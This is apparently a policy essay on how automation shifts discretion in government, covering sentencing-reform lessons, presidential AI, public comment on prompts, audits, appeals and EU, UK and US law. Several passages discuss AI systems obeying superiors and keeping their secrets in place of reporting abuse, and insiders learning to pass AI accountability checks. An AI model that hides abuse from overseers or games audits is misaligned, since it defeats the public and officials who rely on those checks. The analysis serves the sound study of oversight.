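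A shared rule doesn't necessarily produce more mistakes on average, but it concentrates them. Suppose 100 caseworkers handle 1,000 claims each, and each has a 5% chance of misreading a rule in a way that spoils all their decisions. On average, 5,000 claims go wrong. A program with a 5% chance of containing the same mistake also gets 5,000 claims wrong on average, but it gets either none or all 100,000 wrong. The agency therefore has good reason to check the program far more carefully than it could check any caseworker. If it doesn't, and the program is wrong, claimants can't reapply in the hope of getting a better caseworker, and there may be more appeals than the system can handle.

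How much harm such a mistake does depends on who bears the consequences. Dedyaev contrasts Michigan's fraud detection system, which left unemployed people to bear the consequences of false accusations, with a homelessness prevention programme in Los Angeles County that deliberately leaves the cost of errors with the government. If the programme's prediction is wrong, the government may help someone who would have managed alone.

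### Do several decision-makers correct one another?

Zimring had argued that three discretions may be better than one. Schulhofer (1979), in *Prosecutorial Discretion and Federal Sentencing Reform*, applied the idea to a Senate forerunner of the 1984 Act. The bill would have restricted judges and the Parole Commission but not prosecutors, and Schulhofer warned that it might make sentences more unequal.

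Adding decision-makers reduces errors only if the later ones look at what the earlier ones did and correct for it. Suppose instead that each of three officials randomly adds six months to a prison sentence or subtracts six months from it. A quarter of sentences will be 18 months too long or too short, and the rest will be off by six months. With only one such official, every sentence would be off by six months, so the other two increase the average error.

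Schulhofer described how judges could do this without often using their power. Judges usually accepted the sentence a prosecutor recommended as part of a plea deal, because defendants would otherwise stop pleading guilty in return for recommendations. But a few refusals showed lawyers what a judge would accept, and the lawyers adjusted later deals to match. An official's power to refuse can therefore influence decisions even if the official almost never uses it. Schulhofer cautioned, however, that solid evidence on who really controlled sentences was "virtually nonexistent".

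Designers can respond to front-line officials in the same way, as ICE did when it adjusted its detention tool so that supervisors would override it less often. But ICE had no evidence that the supervisors were right, and adjusting a system to match the people who check it can make it repeat their mistakes.

Schulhofer also worried about the quality of the decisions, because the power judges lost would go to assistant US attorneys, who were "far younger and less experienced" and worked mostly out of sight. Critics make a similar complaint about software designers, who may have no legal training and may owe their duties to a vendor. In *Curbing Algorithmic Kafka*, a Dutch doctoral thesis on how public bodies design algorithms, Nouws (2026) adds that public servants underestimate their own influence because they don't think of themselves as designers. An official who approves a data field as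 a technical detail may be making policy without noticing.

The judges in the Second Circuit study had plenty of experience and still disagreed, so experience is not a complete answer. Unlike a judge, who has to decide the case in front of her, a designer can consult lawyers and test a rule before it affects anyone. But someone has to insist on that preparation. Sahil Lavingia, for example, wrote the first version of the tool for reviewing veterans' contracts on his second day in the job. Nouws proposes a defined position for a designer responsible for the whole system, with checks and balances inside the design process.

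### Power at the top

Automation tends to move power up an organisation, which raises a problem that sentencing reformers hardly faced. *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (Rozenshtein, 2025) argues that the real limits on American presidents have always been practical. No president can supervise nearly three million employees, who may delay an order, interpret it narrowly or never learn what the president wants. A language model trained on the president's speeches and orders could check every memo against the president's preferences. It could even generate a presidential position on matters the president has never considered, such as wetlands permits or organic labels.

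Rozenshtein also expects automated enforcement to make punishment harsher than legislators intended. Congress sets penalties on the assumption that officials will ignore most minor violations. If only one offender in 50 pays a $500 fine, an offence costs $10 on average. Software that catches everyone raises the average to $500 without a vote. Congress would have to pass a new law lowering the fine to restore the original level of punishment.

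*Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* (O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter, 2026) describes the checks on abuse that disappear when AI replaces federal employees. The law protects employees who refuse illegal orders, and a later administration may prosecute those who obey them. Employees also report abuses to journalists and Congress, as they did with Abu Ghraib prison. O'Keefe and colleagues expect government AI systems, by default, to obey their superiors and keep their secrets.

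Defenders of presidential control can answer that unelected officials have no right to frustrate a policy voters chose. The Supreme Court moved toward this view on 29 June 2026, when it overruled, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, a 1935 precedent that had let Congress protect the heads of expert agencies from dismissal by the president. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, interprets the decision as an attempt to make government easier to understand by concentrating responsibility in one person whom voters can identify. Rozenshtein thinks friction inside the bureaucracy protects liberty, and argues that the case for presidential control leads to an absurd conclusion. If only the president speaks for the whole nation, the most democratic government possible would be a system that copies the president's preferences into every decision.

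But friction can obstruct good policies as easily as bad ones. Officials can resist their superiors by refusing to carry out an unlawful arrest or by ignoring a lawful instruction to release people. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that a president's ability to carry out a policy agenda has significant benefits, and they leave open when friction is essential.

Other writers disagree about where central power would end up. DiNapoli (2026), in *The Inevitable Presidential AI Model*, thinks the greater danger is a single model in the Oval Office that gathers information from every agency and advises the president. Most current restrictions on government AI come from executive orders and agency directives, which do not legally bind the president. The main legal limits would be constitutional rights, record-keeping rules and any conditions Congress attached to funding. *The Chancellor Trap*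 (2026) argues that control would instead pass from the ruler to the automated systems that filter what the ruler sees. It cites Robodebt, which it says shielded Cabinet from the effects of its own policy. Robodebt is weak evidence about software, because officials kept income averaging out of the Cabinet submission.

These arguments are mostly forecasts. Rozenshtein's real-world example of presidential control is modest. DOGE used one of Meta's models to sort federal employees' replies to an email about resigning. Central power also doesn't depend on advanced AI. The acting chair of the National Endowment for the Humanities gave way to two men with a spreadsheet and political backing. Still, he was able to object, and he later had to testify about what happened. A government that replaced such officials with software would have fewer people who could object or testify.

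### What can prosecutors' guidelines teach?

Sentencing reformers learned that a rule limiting one official's discretion leaves another's untouched. Schulhofer proposed regulating both officials. The Sentencing Commission would also write guidelines on when judges should accept a deal that reduced the charges, and would publish how much a guilty plea should reduce a sentence. Prosecutors could still choose the charge, but a judge would compare each bargain with a public standard before it took effect. If Congress was unwilling to do this, Schulhofer wanted it to give judges much more discretion, and normally to let them decide whether an offender went to prison at all.

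Congress bound judges tightly and left charging to the Justice Department. The Sentencing Commission eventually responded to prosecutors' power with real offence sentencing, which Schulhofer had already called unwise and ultimately unworkable. The later record of fact bargaining supports at least part of that warning.

Rules that prosecutors write for themselves, like the Justice Department's charging memos, are easier to adopt but harder to enforce. Washington State put charging standards into a statute in the 1980s, but the statute made them only guidance for prosecutors, which defendants could not enforce.

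New Jersey's courts were more demanding. State law let prosecutors waive mandatory prison terms for certain drug crimes as part of a plea deal. In *State v. Vasquez* (1992), the New Jersey Supreme Court required prosecutors to put their reasons on the record, so that a judge could overturn an arbitrary decision. Counties still followed different policies, and in *State v. Brimage* (1998) the court ordered the state's attorney general to write consistent guidelines for all of them. The rulings gave defendants an outside check on the prosecutor and also moved some of local prosecutors' discretion to the attorney general, who in 2021 told prosecutors throughout the state to waive the mandatory terms for nonviolent drug offences.

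The same problem will arise if a government regulates only one part of an automated system. A right to have an official review the result doesn't govern how the threshold is set, and even if the threshold is public, the agency can still choose which records to use. A remedy has to apply to whoever now makes the choice and let someone outside that person's office correct it.

### Public comment on thresholds and prompts

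In the United States, an agency that wants to make a binding rule must often publish a draft, invite comments and answer the significant objections. A court can strike the rule down if the agency's reasoning is poor. Danielle Citron's *Technological Due Process* (2008) argued that agencies should not automate policies that have skipped this procedure. Requiring it would directly constrain the people who design the system. If the requirement had applied to ICE's detention tool in 2017, ICE would have had to announce and defend its plan to stop the tool from recommending release before making the change.

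In *Rulemaking and Inscrutable Automated Decision Tools* (2019), Katherine Strandburg compares designing a decision tool to making a rule. She argues that the public can still comment usefully when no one can explain how a model combines its inputs, because the agency can explain the goal it chose, the data it used and the tests it ran. Explaining how the model will treat an unusual case is much harder. Prompts have a similar problem, since anyone can read the words "at all" in a question about grants, but commenters would need results from sample cases to see how much those words matter.

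The law is a bigger obstacle. The federal Administrative Procedure Act exempts matters relating to grants, benefits and contracts from public comment, so it would not have required comment on the humanities grants or the veterans' contracts. It also exempts interpretive rules, which explain what an agency thinks existing law means. In *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* (2015), the Supreme Court held that judges may not require more public comment than the Act does.

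The procedure is also slow. Caputo notes that a recent revision of an air-quality standard took three years to change one number and attracted 700,000 comments. An agency that had to follow this procedure for every word of a prompt might leave known errors in place. Caputo would require a public notice only for a "material" change, one that significantly alters the results, the reasons behind them or the people they affect. The agency would explain the expected effect but would not normally need a full round of comments.

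An agency that tracks only its approval rate can miss most of the effect of changing a prompt. Suppose it runs 10,000 old claims through its current prompt and a proposed one, and approvals fall from 6,200 to 6,100. That drop of one percentage point could mean that 800 approvals became refusals and 700 refusals became approvals, so 1,500 people would get a different answer. Whoever decides how many changed answers count as material also gains some power, although the agency can limit that power by setting the number publicly in advance.

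### Contracts, logs and audits

Deirdre Mulligan and Kenneth Bamberger argued in *Procurement as Policy* (2019) that agencies make policy when they buy machine learning systems, but treat the purchase as an ordinary commercial decision. They wanted agencies to deliberate about the choices built into a system before buying it, and to insist on designs that keep those choices visible. A contract can bind a vendor that administrative law does not cover. Caputo would use contracts to secure the right to audit the system, access to its data and the ability to switch suppliers. These terms help only if the agency employs people who can use them, and Arkansas apparently did not.

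*Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* (O'Keefe, 2026) proposes that Congress approve advanced AI systems before the executive branch deploys them for the most dangerous uses. This would give a body outside the president's control a say in the decision. Rozenshtein points out that any such law would be difficult to pass because presidents can veto limits on their own power.

A less demanding measure is to log every change. Caputo proposes that each important government system have a "Model and System Dossier" that records its purpose, data, test results and successive versions, and names the officials who can authorise changes. The dossier would become part of the record that a court examines. When a vendor claims that details are trade secrets, a court could let the challengers' experts see them in confidence.

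Greater openness has a drawback besides helping people game the system. *AI Governance under Political Turnover* (2026) argues that procedures designed to make AI decisions accountable can also help a later government manipulate them. Its insiders inherit a clear description of what the checks test, and can learn to pass them while still getting the result they want. Secrecy would not prevent this, because the new government would still inherit the internal files. The argument is therefore a better reason for having checks run by someone other than the government of the day than for secrecy.

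Audits could provide such checks. Under Caputo's proposal, a court would presume that the technical side of a decision was reasonable if the agency had tested and monitored its system to a defined standard and an independent auditor had confirmed this. Claimants could still win by showing a specific flaw. Judges would only have to decide whether the agency had followed the audit rules, so they would not need to understand the model.

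The auditor's independence is the weak point. Caputo suggests combining units inside agencies with inspectors general and the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress. Rozenshtein warns that agencies may capture the inspectors general who oversee them. An auditor can also approve a system that performs well at the wrong task. If the IRS asked only whether its model found wrongly claimed credits, the model might pass easily while selecting Black taxpayers for audit at a higher rate. Caputo's dossier would have to include results for different groups, which should expose the gap, but someone accountable would still have to decide whether the goal justified that gap.

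### Appeals that correct the rule

An appeal gives a claimant little protection if the person who hears it must apply the same rule, as in Australian aged care. Even when a reviewer can change the result, the agency may keep applying the rule to everyone else, as happened under Robodebt.

An agency has a financial reason to correct a faulty rule's errors only for the people who appeal. Suppose the rule wrongly refuses 1,000 people $5,000 each, which saves the agency $5 million. If 50 of them appeal and win, the agency pays out $250,000 and keeps $4.75 million. If it had to reopen every case the rule affected, it would keep nothing, and it would have a much stronger reason to test the rule before using it.

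Dedyaev regards appeals as the only built-in way for a welfare system that has drifted towards control to become more supportive again. Other routes, such as lawsuits, new laws and public scandals, come from outside. The drift happens because an agency can easily count the money it saves and the violations it detects within a budget year, while the harm it prevents is hard to count. Successful appeals let the agency see some of the harm its errors cause.

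Reopening every case also has drawbacks. Caputo points out that if a court cancelled all of a system's decisions, millions of people might be left waiting for new ones, including many whom the flaw never affected. A court can instead order the agency to fix the flaw while existing decisions stand. Caputo accepts that this may not be enough if the system has systematically refused eligible people.

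### Automated decisions under current law

European law comes closest to tracing power to its source. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. It makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises with suitable safeguards. A government can therefore automate benefit decisions if its legislature passes such a law.

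On 7 December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company. A lender had refused a loan to an applicant with a poor SCHUFA score. SCHUFA told the applicant the score and roughly how it calculated scores, but kept the details secret. The court rejected the argument that only the lender had made a decision. Under that argument, neither business would have had to explain the refusal, because the lender did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score and SCHUFA had not refused the loan.

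This rule applies to the earlier stage when that stage effectively determines the result, and American sentencing reform lacked a rule of this kind. Its reach depends on how heavily the recipient relies on the score, which can be hard to establish. A lender that refuses nearly everyone with a low score clearly relies on it heavily. The case of Virginia's judges would be harder to decide, because they rejected more than half of their tool's recommendations for an alternative to prison. The rule may also not cover a vendor that sells a scoring program but does not run it.

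In November 2025, the European Commission proposed loosening Article 22. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, describes this as a move away from a general ban on fully automated decisions. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, warned that automated decisions could become the default in areas like employment and credit, with human intervention reduced to a formality. National governments seem to have resisted the proposal. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that an early compromise text in the Council, where those governments negotiate, appeared to remove the changes to Article 22. The Council agreed its position on 21 October 2026, according to its *Digital rulebook* (2026). Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) reports that the European Parliament should settle its position in February and then negotiate with the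 Council. Until they agree on a new law, the existing Article 22 still applies.

The EU's AI Act regulates systems as well as individual decisions. It lists high-risk uses, including many in public benefits, policing, migration and the courts. Providers of systems for these uses must manage risks, keep technical records and design for human oversight, so the duties apply to designers before a bad decision harms anyone. But the EU has postponed these duties. The law firm Cooley says an amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, and according to AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, the rules for the listed uses will now apply from 2 December 2027.

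Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since relaxed Article 22. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose new rules on automated decisions took effect on 5 February 2026, generally lets organisations make significant decisions without meaningful human involvement. But they must tell people about such decisions, let them respond and contest the result, and provide human intervention on request. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. The Act makes it harder to pass off a token human check as a real one, because the involvement must be meaningful. However, most of its safeguards begin after the decision, and a review may change one person's result without changing the threshold.

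The United States has no general federal equivalent of Article 22. People who lose benefits can rely on constitutional due process, which requires fair notice and a chance to be heard, and on state law. In a memorandum of 3 April 2025, the White House budget office told federal agencies to speed up their use of AI, but also to test high-impact systems before deployment, monitor them, provide human oversight and offer people a way to appeal. Agencies had a year to comply, and their chief AI officers can waive the requirements.

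Those safeguards cover a small part of the AI uses that agencies report. According to Caputo, the inventory published in April 2026 listed 3,611 uses, and agencies had classed 445 of them as high-impact. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Trump promised to drain the swamp. AI is making it unfireable* counts 1,818 of the 3,611 as deployed or in pilot. An agency avoids the extra duties if it does not class a system as high-impact, so the officials who classify systems control which designers have to meet those duties. The president can change or withdraw the memorandum without asking Congress.
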